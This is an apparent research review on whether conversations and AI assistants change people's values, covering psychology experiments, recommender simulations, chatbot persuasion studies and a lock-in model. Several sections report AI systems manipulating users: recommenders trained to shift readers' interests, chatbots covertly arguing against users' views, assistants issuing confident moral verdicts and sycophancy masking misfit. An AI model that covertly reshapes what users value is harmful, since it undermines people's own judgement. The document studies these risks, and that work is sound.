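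A later experiment by the psychologist Gregory Maio and colleagues makes Rokeach's account harder to accept. It is one of 25 reviewed in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed participants invented rankings of values and attributed them to their peers. Participants compared these rankings with their own, read a short essay about the values the "peers" had put first, and wrote down why the peers might admire those values. The researchers chose at random whether the favoured values concerned personal success, other people's welfare, openness to change, or tradition and security. Overall, participants came to rate the favoured values as more important and the opposite values as less important.

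If the method only exposed existing contradictions, the researchers shouldn't have been able to pick the direction of change at random. A defender of Rokeach could reply that most people neglect every kind of value at times, so being reminded of any value can make them feel inconsistent. But then finding an inconsistency is weak evidence of which value was more truly the person's own.

The method has also failed. McLellan describes an attempt to make black students at a southern university more militant. The experimenter told them that students who ranked "a world at peace" first seemed unrealistic about the oppression of black people. Their rankings differed from the control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan suggests that these students may not have thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so they had no inconsistency to discover. This is plausible,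 but McLellan concedes that nobody in this line of research had measured how participants saw themselves. Without such a measure, a supporter of the theory can explain any result by deciding afterwards whether there was an inconsistency.

### When people give reasons

Maio and James Olson proposed that people hold many values as truisms. Nearly everyone around them agrees that helping others is good, for example, so they have never needed arguments for it. If someone asks them why it matters, they have to come up with reasons on the spot, and may then change how important they think it is. Russo and colleagues report that in Maio and Olson's experiments, people who listed reasons why concern for others was important or unimportant to them then rated it higher.

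This supports the causal claim, but it also implies that values people have often had to defend should be harder to change. In another experiment in the review, participants wrote arguments for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it. After reading the essay, they rated equality more than half a standard deviation higher than a control group did. So articulating a value can also protect it from later change. If Hanna's assistant had asked her in March to explain why ambition mattered to her, she might have been less open to her friend's suggestion in June.

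How long such effects last is harder to say, because only two of the 25 experiments listed by Russo and colleagues retested participants weeks or months later. In one of them, Arieli and colleagues had participants spend 30 minutes reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling a time they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade a panel that kindness matters. The effect was about 0.5 standard deviations in a test on the same day and about 0.4 in an experiment with a retest after four weeks. Because the session combined all three activities, we can't tell how much the writing contributed.

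People can also rate a value as more important without having stated any values. School pupils who watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* rated adventure, independence and concern for all people and nature as more important. A higher rating just after a task may therefore show only that the person has the value in mind.

Giving reasons for their preferences can lead people to choose things they end up liking less. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and they were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson argues that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words, such as a funny caption,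 and choose on that basis, but that their original taste returns when the reasons fade.

The poster experiment supports the causal claim, since giving reasons changed what students chose. It is also evidence against the constitutive claim in this case, because the students seem to have had a taste that existed before their reasons and outlasted them. Taylor could answer that listing reasons for a few minutes is likely to produce an unfaithful articulation, and that regret is a sign of one. But if people can't tell at the time whether their words are faithful, an assistant that acts immediately on what they say could act on a reason as unfaithful as the funny caption.

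### Defending an answer one never gave

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for a different one and ask the person to explain it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a paper questionnaire about moral principles and current moral issues. After people had marked their answers, the researchers used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When asked to explain their views, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued clearly at least once for the opposite of what they had marked.

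*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, on whether such arguments have a lasting effect. The researchers reversed some of the participants' answers on political issues, then asked half the participants only to confirm their answers and the other half to give arguments as well. In the first experiment, participants corrected about half of the reversals. A week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had given arguments had moved considerably further. The second experiment had the same results.

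This is strong evidence for the causal claim, because both groups saw false answers but only one had to argue for them. But the experiments were about particular political issues rather than people's basic values, and a week is a short time.

People may defend a reversed answer because they had no real opinion in the first place, which would support the constitutive claim, or because they had one but forgot what they marked and trusted the sheet in front of them. Participants caught many of the reversals, which suggests that at least some of their opinions were quite definite.

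People also seem to change their opinions after writing in favour of a view they reject, even when nobody has deceived them about their earlier answers. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs, and often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. This should happen more when they feel free to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse did not change more than those who had little choice. But people who argued against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral.

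In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers et al. (2024) stress that they tested only one way of producing dissonance and could not have refuted the whole theory. The failed prediction still matters here because Rokeach's explanation is related to dissonance theory. But people can change their views after writing something even if psychologists are wrong about why.

### When a choice only reveals a preference

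In a classic experiment on choice, people rate several objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate all the objects again. The chosen object's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rate a blue mug and a green mug at 6 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, and if these people rated the mugs many times, fifty of them would average 6.5 for blue and 5.5 for green, while the other fifty would average the reverse. Each person takes the mug they like more and then rates both again. The chosen mugs now average 6.5 and the rejected mugs 5.5. This one-point gap comes from preferences people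 already had, which their choices revealed, though it looks like an effect of choosing.

Chen and Risen also had people rank objects twice before choosing between them. The objects people later chose tended to rise between the first ranking and the second, before any choice could have affected them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of experiments designed to avoid this problem and concluded that choosing changes preferences as well as revealing them.

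The experiments by Rokeach and Strandberg avoid this criticism because they used random assignment, so rough ratings affect all the compared groups equally. The criticism does apply when people choose for themselves to talk about their values. Hanna may have raised the subject of her hours with her friend because she was already having doubts. If so, she might have asked for two evenings at home even without the conversation. A company would have the same problem if it compared users who discuss their values with its chatbot to users who don't.

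### How values can be stable and still change

Evidence for stability comes mostly from surveys that question the same people again years later. Many use questionnaires by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory originally listed ten basic values, including achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. According to Russo and colleagues, these values change most in adolescence and are moderately to highly stable from young adulthood, with some changes around events such as becoming a parent, emigrating or living through a war. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), a study of two long-running German surveys, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues note that researchers broadly assume values remain rather stable throughout life.

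This is compatible with the experiments, partly because "stable" in such surveys usually refers to rank-order stability, which is high if the people who care most about achievement in the first survey still care most about it in the last. Suppose researchers rank 100 people by how much they value achievement, and over the next year Hanna drops from 10th place to 60th. The 50 people who pass her each move up one place, and nobody else moves. The correlation between the two rankings is still 0.985, where 1 means no change in rank. The survey would show almost perfect stability even though Hanna values achievement much less than she did a year earlier.

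A whole population's values can also change without affecting this correlation. If everyone's rating of achievement fell by two points, people would still rank in the same order.

Researchers can instead compare the order of one person's values at two times. McLellan cites Rokeach's finding that the typical correlation between a student's two rankings was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the group. For individual students, it ranged from below −0.30 (a partly reversed order) to above 0.90. Some of these differences must come from the difficulty of the task, since Rokeach reported that many people were sure they had ranked the values more or less at random. We can't determine from the correlations whether these people had definite priorities that they struggled to express or, as the constitutive claim would allow, no definite order to report.

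People can also keep ranking a value the same while changing what they mean by it. McLellan draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. At an early stage, equality means that everyone gets the same and nobody has special privileges. Later it means that everyone has to follow the same rules, and later still that everyone has equal opportunities and basic rights. Someone who ranked equality third throughout would appear not to have changed.

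McLellan's data give this some support. Among students at the highest of three levels of moral reasoning, the ranking they gave equality predicted their racial attitudes significantly better than it did among students at the lower levels. But he compared different students, so he didn't show that any one student's idea of equality had changed.

The history of the word "equality" may offer another example. Rokeach and Sandra Ball-Rokeach compared surveys of Americans in *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* and found that equality lost more importance than any other value. Yet other national surveys found that antiracist attitudes became much more common over the same period. Perhaps by 1981 the word made people think of particular policies they disliked, but the rankings can't confirm this.

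The long-term surveys count against the extreme causal claim that every conversation about what matters to someone reorders their values. Adults have such conversations all their lives, so if the claim were true, the surveys would show much less stability. The surveys are almost no evidence against the new-distinctions claim, because respondents have to answer in the terms the researchers chose.

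Rokeach's experiment has a similar limitation. The experimenter contrasted wanting freedom for oneself with wanting it for everyone, a distinction that may have been new to some students. But "freedom for everyone" wasn't one of the 18 values, so a student who adopted the distinction could express it only by moving "freedom" and "equality" up or down.

### When an AI describes someone's values

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a language model describes people's values to them, and they decide whether to accept the description. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a companion that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and sent 159 messages on average. Day was instructed to talk like a curious friend but was not asked to find out about values. Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-question survey, which in its newer form covers 19 values. A language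 model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer.

The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. On a six-point scale, the model came within one point of the participant's answer 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would be that close 44% of the time. A model that based its predictions only on what young adults tend to value would also do better than chance, without any information about the individual. The model tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

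Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the one based on their own answers, and five preferred the AI's. One of those five realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought that, like other Koreans, she had kept too close to the middle of the scale. Their preference for the AI's chart therefore doesn't mean that the AI was a better judge of the five participants' values than they were.

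The participants' reactions to the model's reasons are more revealing. One woman had rated caring for nature at 5, and the model had given it a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she cared about nature but was doing little about it. She was distinguishing caring from acting, which her score of 5 didn't capture. This is a small example of what the new-distinctions claim describes, although the distinction is familiar and she may just have been reminded of it.

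In another case, a man had rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading this, he agreed that he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, since a month of silence about national security is poor evidence that someone doesn't value it. But he may also have noticed something true about himself. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) adds that several participants noticed this bias in themselves as it was happening.

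Participants also resisted the model's scores. A woman had told Day that she lived as though she was embarrassed to exist, so the model gave her the highest score for wanting to avoid being shamed by others. She had given herself a 3 and said she didn't really care what others thought of her. Another participant explained that the shame he inflicted on himself was different from public humiliation. As Taylor would expect, they could distinguish kinds of shame that the model had treated as the same.

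The study shows that some people will revise how they describe themselves after reading an AI's explanation. It supports the causal claim less strongly than the experiments with control groups do, because it had no comparison group that received, for example, someone else's chart, and Yun and colleagues don't report asking participants to repeat the survey. Choice blindness is another reason for caution, because people who defend answers they never gave could also accept a portrait that doesn't fit them. The moral graph trial was larger, but its evidence on this point also consists only of self-reports.

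Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied feelings instead of values, but Taylor's argument covers both. Twenty-eight people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each account more constructively ("I failed" might become "I am learning"). Most participants felt less negative afterwards. They found the new versions closer to the people they hoped to be, but also less authentic and less their own. A new description can therefore improve someone's mood even if they don't accept it as true. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether the new descriptions came to feel more authentic later.

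### Discovering a value or creating one

None of these experiments can easily distinguish discovering a value from creating one, because a change like Hanna's is consistent with both. Measuring values better beforehand wouldn't settle this, because a vague answer at that stage would also be consistent with both.

Researchers could learn more by giving similar people different interpretations of their behaviour. They might recruit people who work late and aren't sure why, and randomly assign each to a conversation suggesting either that they are avoiding something or that they are devoted to their craft. If people rejected a suggestion that didn't fit and both groups reached the same description, that would be evidence that they had discovered something about themselves. If most people adopted whichever description they heard, it would seem to have come from the conversation. The experiments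 with invented peers and reversed answers suggest that many people would adopt the description they heard, at least for a while.

Diaries from the preceding months would be a further check. If they fitted one description much better than the other, there was probably already a motive to discover. An equally good fit with both would leave open whether a clearer motive had gone unrecorded or had not yet formed.

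## Evidence on whether AI systems change what users value

If a friend's interpretation could change what Hanna wanted, her assistant's might too, and that assistant may be talking to millions of other people. Researchers have measured many effects of AI systems on their users, but few of these studies measured values.

An assistant that misleads Hanna about the promotion's hours changes one of her beliefs. If it convinces her that governments should limit overtime, it changes her opinion on a policy, and if it plays piano music every evening until she likes it, it changes a taste. It changes a value only if she comes to care more or less about something like achievement or family, or begins to judge her desires by a different standard. People can change their opinions without changing their values. For example, someone who cares about the poor may turn against a tax after learning that it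 would hurt them.

### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender system can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a program will make its users easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the program doesn't act on it, for example because training rewards only immediate results.

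Krueger and colleagues began with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current score but takes a whole point off the next one. Cooperating therefore earns more points in the long run, and it stands for any action that gives up immediate reward for a later one, such as shaping a user's interests. Training rewarded only the current round, so the program should have learned to defect, and with basic training methods it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Q-learning, another common method, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs even without population-based training.

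Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with simulated readers. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable to exploit the incentive to change readers' interests. To remove this incentive, the team rotated the programs among copies of the environment, so that a program would leave before it could benefit from changing one set of users. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

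Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking for such changes before a recommender is released to the public. In their simulation, users drifted towards tastes that the recommendations made easier to satisfy. They trained a neural network on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

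| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, rewarded for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender scored highest on users' current preferences, but by their original preferences, their new choices had slightly negative value. The last recommender did much better on the other two standards, as expected, because its training rewarded it for meeting them. It also scored about 30% lower on current preferences, which the researchers use as their measure of engagement. They call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the network's predictions, which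 matters because a real company can't observe its users' preferences directly.

These experiments show that training can give a system an incentive to change its users even if nobody intended it, and that designers can weaken that incentive by choosing a standard of comparison. They don't show that real users change. Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated readers to change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice.

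Field experiments published since then have mostly concerned politics. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. On X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks made some of their opinions more conservative. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect. Perhaps an algorithm's influence persists after someone turns it off, which could also explain the result at Meta. Neither experiment tested whether the algorithm made users easier to satisfy.

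### Chatbots, beliefs and political opinions

In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. When the AI offered relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade them, their belief fell by about 12 points, roughly as much as when it was told to. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade them without evidence or reasoned argument. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, so this influence passes the test of still working when its target knows about it. The study found a change in what people believe about the world, which needn't involve any change in what they care about.

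AI systems can also change political opinions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. David Rand, a senior author of several earlier experiments, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that an AI could make them more confident.

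All these experiments put people into conversations they might never have started. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that despite such results there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

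The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the effect faded to a third of its size within a month, as in Rand's American experiments, it would still be about 7 points.

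Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is the best available evidence against the fear that everyday chatbots will change people's politics without their noticing. It is less reassuring in Hanna's case. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert one may have had few chances to argue, whereas an assistant that manages Hanna's calendar deals with her working hours every day. She might also ask it directly whether she is right to stay late, which would give it another chance.

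### People who ask for a verdict

People do ask chatbots such questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked. To protect users' privacy, the study used language models to read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest.

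On the paper's definition, an interaction distorts someone's value judgements if it moves them away from the person's own values. Transcripts seldom reveal what those values are, so the researchers mainly measured "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. They rated it on four levels:

- none, if the AI helps users clarify their own values;
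- mild, if users occasionally ask for its opinion on values but keep their own authority;
- moderate, if they regularly treat it as the arbiter of right and wrong;
- severe, if they systematically hand their moral judgement over to it.

In a summary of the research, Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations reach the severe level, about 1 in 210 the moderate level and about 1 in 70 the mild level. At 100 million conversations a day, nearly 48,000 would be severe. These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the moderate rate is ten times the severe rate, so one-level errors could change the estimates substantially.

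In many of the moderate and severe cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI gave a confident verdict, sometimes calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Not seeking out persuasion seems to have protected people in the political experiment, but these users lacked that protection because they asked for the AI's judgment.

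Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as expressions of regret. They found signs of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case of distorted value judgements, but caution that their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. People may lose touch with their values so gradually that they notice only years later. A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations did contain some signs of distorted value judgements, though people may be especially likely to rate conversations that went badly or unusually well.

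Looking for regret would also miss anyone like Elsa, who is delighted with what her companion did to her. If Hanna's motives were unsettled in March, a confident "you're just ambitious" might have settled them, and she would have had no earlier view to regret losing.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, so a developer who trained a model directly on these ratings could reward it for giving verdicts. To test whether Anthropic's training has this effect, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such answers. They had a model produce 32 replies to each, then selected the reply that scored highest on one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering replies changed little. The preference model did not have the strong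 bias that users' ratings suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either.

### Measuring values before and after a chat

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a third of the questions in Schwartz's 57-question survey. Before writing their second piece of advice, three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. A fourth group instead read a fixed text written by an AI. The chatbots' instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations.

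Compared with the readers, all three chatbot groups shifted towards personal goals and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the shift came from values such as achievement and power. The difference was close to zero by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. The typical session took less than half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active during a judgement from a person's broader priorities, and think only the active values changed. But a temporary shift could still matter if Hanna accepted a job during it.

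The chatbots' replies may not have caused the shift. People in the chatbot groups typed out their thoughts about the dilemma before giving advice, while the fourth group only read. On Charles Taylor's account, putting the problem into words could itself have changed what seemed important to them. A group that typed its thoughts into a text box and got no reply would help separate the two explanations.

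*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a lasting change. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgement. For four other acts, they instead talked to a second chatbot about something unrelated to morality. The researchers retested 47 of the participants about two weeks later.

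When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after the unrelated conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

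One weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Because ratings are imprecise, unusually high or low ones tend to be closer to the middle the second time, even without a chatbot. The comparison ratings started near the middle on average, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the drift as an explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been a stronger safeguard.

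Even if the effect is real, people can judge an act less harshly without changing their values. A participant may care about fairness as much as before but now suspect that the manager's relative was going through a hard time. The paper has "moral values" in its title, but it measured verdicts on particular cases. Rahman and colleagues did measure values, but followed people only to the next task. Neither study shows that using an AI lastingly changed what anyone values.

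### How large a change could go unnoticed

Some researchers nonetheless expect deeper effects from long use. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on the long-term risks, which they think include losing trust in one's own judgement and unconsciously adopting an AI's traits or beliefs. They present no new data. They mainly criticise developers for training models on reactions to single conversations, which can't reveal effects that build up over months.

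So far, the case for concern rests on incentives demonstrated in simulations and short-term effects measured in people. No study has proven a lasting change in values, but this is only weak reassurance because small changes are hard to detect. Suppose months of chatbot use moved the importance people give to achievement by 0.034 standard deviations, as much as the covert arguments moved opinions. An experiment that compared two groups once, at the end, would need about 13,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this change. Measuring everyone's values at the start as well would reduce that number, but probably not to the 50 people per group in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. An average change that small could also mask large changes in a few people.

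Velez and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different chatbots for two months. A similar experiment could ask about values instead of economic policy, and test people again long after they had stopped using the chatbot. It would also have to let people describe what matters to them in their own words, since a change like Hanna's might not alter any of her survey answers.

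## What happens when a value model lags behind its user

An assistant can harm someone by acting on values she no longer holds, even if it doesn't change what she values. If Hanna's assistant still protects her late nights in July, it will turn down a dinner she wanted to go to. She will probably notice and correct it. Lock-in, in which the old record also keeps her from changing, would be harder to notice. More frequent updating seems to be the remedy for both.

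### How well assistants notice a change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) tests whether language models keep up with changes in their users' preferences. It uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated people. Occasionally, an event changes several of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. In one example, a woman who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. Later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has to choose among five replies, including one that suits her old preference.

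All 25 models in the main comparison favoured the outdated reply, but only slightly. It made up 29% of their wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. The models also did badly on preferences that had not changed, so much of the difficulty has other causes. A smaller test isolates the failure to update. Given only the conversations that mattered for each of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Software that searches or summarises past conversations did not help, because a user talking about a new job never mentions the preferences it changes.

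Human readers could usually infer a user's new preference from the old one and the conversation about the event. In 87% of 60 cases, at least two of three readers picked the intended answer. But each event had a right answer only because the program that generated the users assigned one. A real chief executive might come to value slow discussion more, or might not yet have made up her mind.

To find out how often events change real preferences, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may only reflect imprecise ratings, and the preferences concerned everyday matters such as food and planning. Since most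 events were not followed by such changes, an assistant that rewrote its record after every event would often discard preferences the person still held. It would do better to ask whether a preference had changed, even though the question might influence the answer.

### The arithmetic of lag

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model what an outdated record could do to the person it describes. They place three things on the same scale. E stands for the values that would serve the person best under current conditions, V for the values she holds, and M for the assistant's record of V. If we leave out random exploration and the influence of friends, two equations describe how V and M change:

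dV/dt = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

In the first equation, experience pulls the person's values towards E at rate w, and the assistant pulls them towards its record at rate α. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the person's values. In the second equation, the record moves towards the person's present values at learning rate λ.

Suppose conditions change steadily, so that E moves at speed v. Eventually, V and M also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind E. We can find V's distance behind E in three steps.

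1. The record moves at speed λ(V − M). For this to equal v, the record must trail the person by V − M = v/λ.
2. The person's values move at speed w(E − V) − α(V − M). Setting this equal to v and replacing V − M with v/λ gives w(E − V) = v + αv/λ.
3. Dividing by w gives the person's lag, E − V = v × (α + λ)/(λw).

The paper's default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05.

| Setting | Lag, as a multiple of the drift speed v |
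| --- | --- |
| No AI influence (α = 0) | 20 |
| Defaults | 40 |
| Faster learning by the assistant (λ = 0.5) | 24 |
| Stronger influence (α = 0.5) | 120 |

Even without an assistant, the person would lag by v/w, or 20 times the drift speed, because learning from experience takes time. The assistant adds a lag of αv/(λw), which is another 20 times the drift speed under the defaults but only 4 times when λ is 0.5. Faster updating therefore removes most of the harm in the basic model.

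People may not easily see that they need it. People in the model use the assistant less when its record fits them badly, but the misfit is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. An influential assistant can therefore hold someone far behind her circumstances without seeming any less accurate to her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The paper also simulates sudden shocks, such as a technological breakthrough that makes old norms obsolete. Recovery took longer when AI influence (α) was stronger, and it slowed sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a run of 150 steps, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly from an extreme shock, while one with α at 0.5 stayed far behind and kept using its assistants. The model's two equations imply that, with the default λ and w, a person closes half the gap in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 when α is 0.1 and 80 when α is 0.5.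 Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the 80 steps to 27. The paper describes the slower population as trapped, but its appendix proves that the effects of a shock always fade eventually, so in this model a single shock causes a long delay rather than permanent lock-in.

The model represents sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user, as a number s between 0 and 1. Greater sycophancy hides more of the misfit from the user. The probability that she uses the assistant is exp(−γ(1 − s)d²), where d is the misfit and γ is her sensitivity to it. If γ is 5, the default, and the misfit is 0.5, she uses the assistant 29% of the time when s is 0 and 78% of the time when s is 0.8. Sycophancy therefore leads her to hand more tasks to an assistant whose record doesn't fit her. It doesn't make her own values lag further, because α doesn't depend on how much she uses the assistant. This is a weakness of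 the model, since someone who gave up an assistant would presumably escape much of its influence.

Faster updating helps less if the assistant also supplies part of what the person learns about the world. If half of that information reaches her through the assistant's record of her values, her lag under the paper's equations is 90 times the drift speed, and raising λ to 0.5 only reduces it to 50 times. Fixed values that a developer builds into the assistant have a more lasting effect. If they influence the record as strongly as the person does, and the other settings stay at their defaults, she ends up halfway between E and the developer's values, even if nothing around her is changing.

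### What the model assumes

All these results depend on α, which nobody has measured. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite show that AI systems can move people's opinions in a direction someone else chose, but not that an assistant with an outdated record draws people back towards their own earlier values. It might do the opposite. If the assistant showed Hanna its note from March, she might wince and change faster.

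The external optimum E raises a deeper problem, because lagging behind it is harmful only if the person would have been right to move towards it. If Hanna's firm began to expect work every weekend, E would move towards overwork, and the model would treat her attachment to evenings at home as a failure to adapt. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish useful from harmful change, and that an anchor to older values could protect people while a society is dismantling human rights.

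Charles Taylor's account doesn't supply a replacement for E. Hanna can compare her views in March and June, but his account doesn't require a final position from which to measure how far behind she is. The model also fixes the dimensions of its value space in advance (60 by default), so people can change position in that space but can't add a new distinction to it.

### When many people share one model

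In 2021, before most people had used a language model, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warned of "value lock-in", drawing on earlier work by Bender and colleagues. A model trained on the language of one period could preserve that period's norms and hold back movements that try to change how people speak. The paper also described a feedback loop in which a model's categories influence how people write, and their writing is then used to train later models.

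Tomašev and colleagues add institutions to such a loop. Suppose laws and customs adjust to what people value at the same rate as people learn from their conditions. Compared with the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, social norms then move half as fast with no AI influence and a third as fast with the default influence. When assistants slow changes in people's values, they also slow the changes those people would have made to institutions.

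*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He, et al., 2025) models a feedback loop that can produce false certainty. For example, 100 people might each estimate the same quantity from their own noisy observations, while an AI system pools their beliefs and reports the result. If they treat the report as independent evidence, they count their own opinions twice, because the report already includes them. The system then pools these overconfident beliefs, and everyone's confidence grows again.

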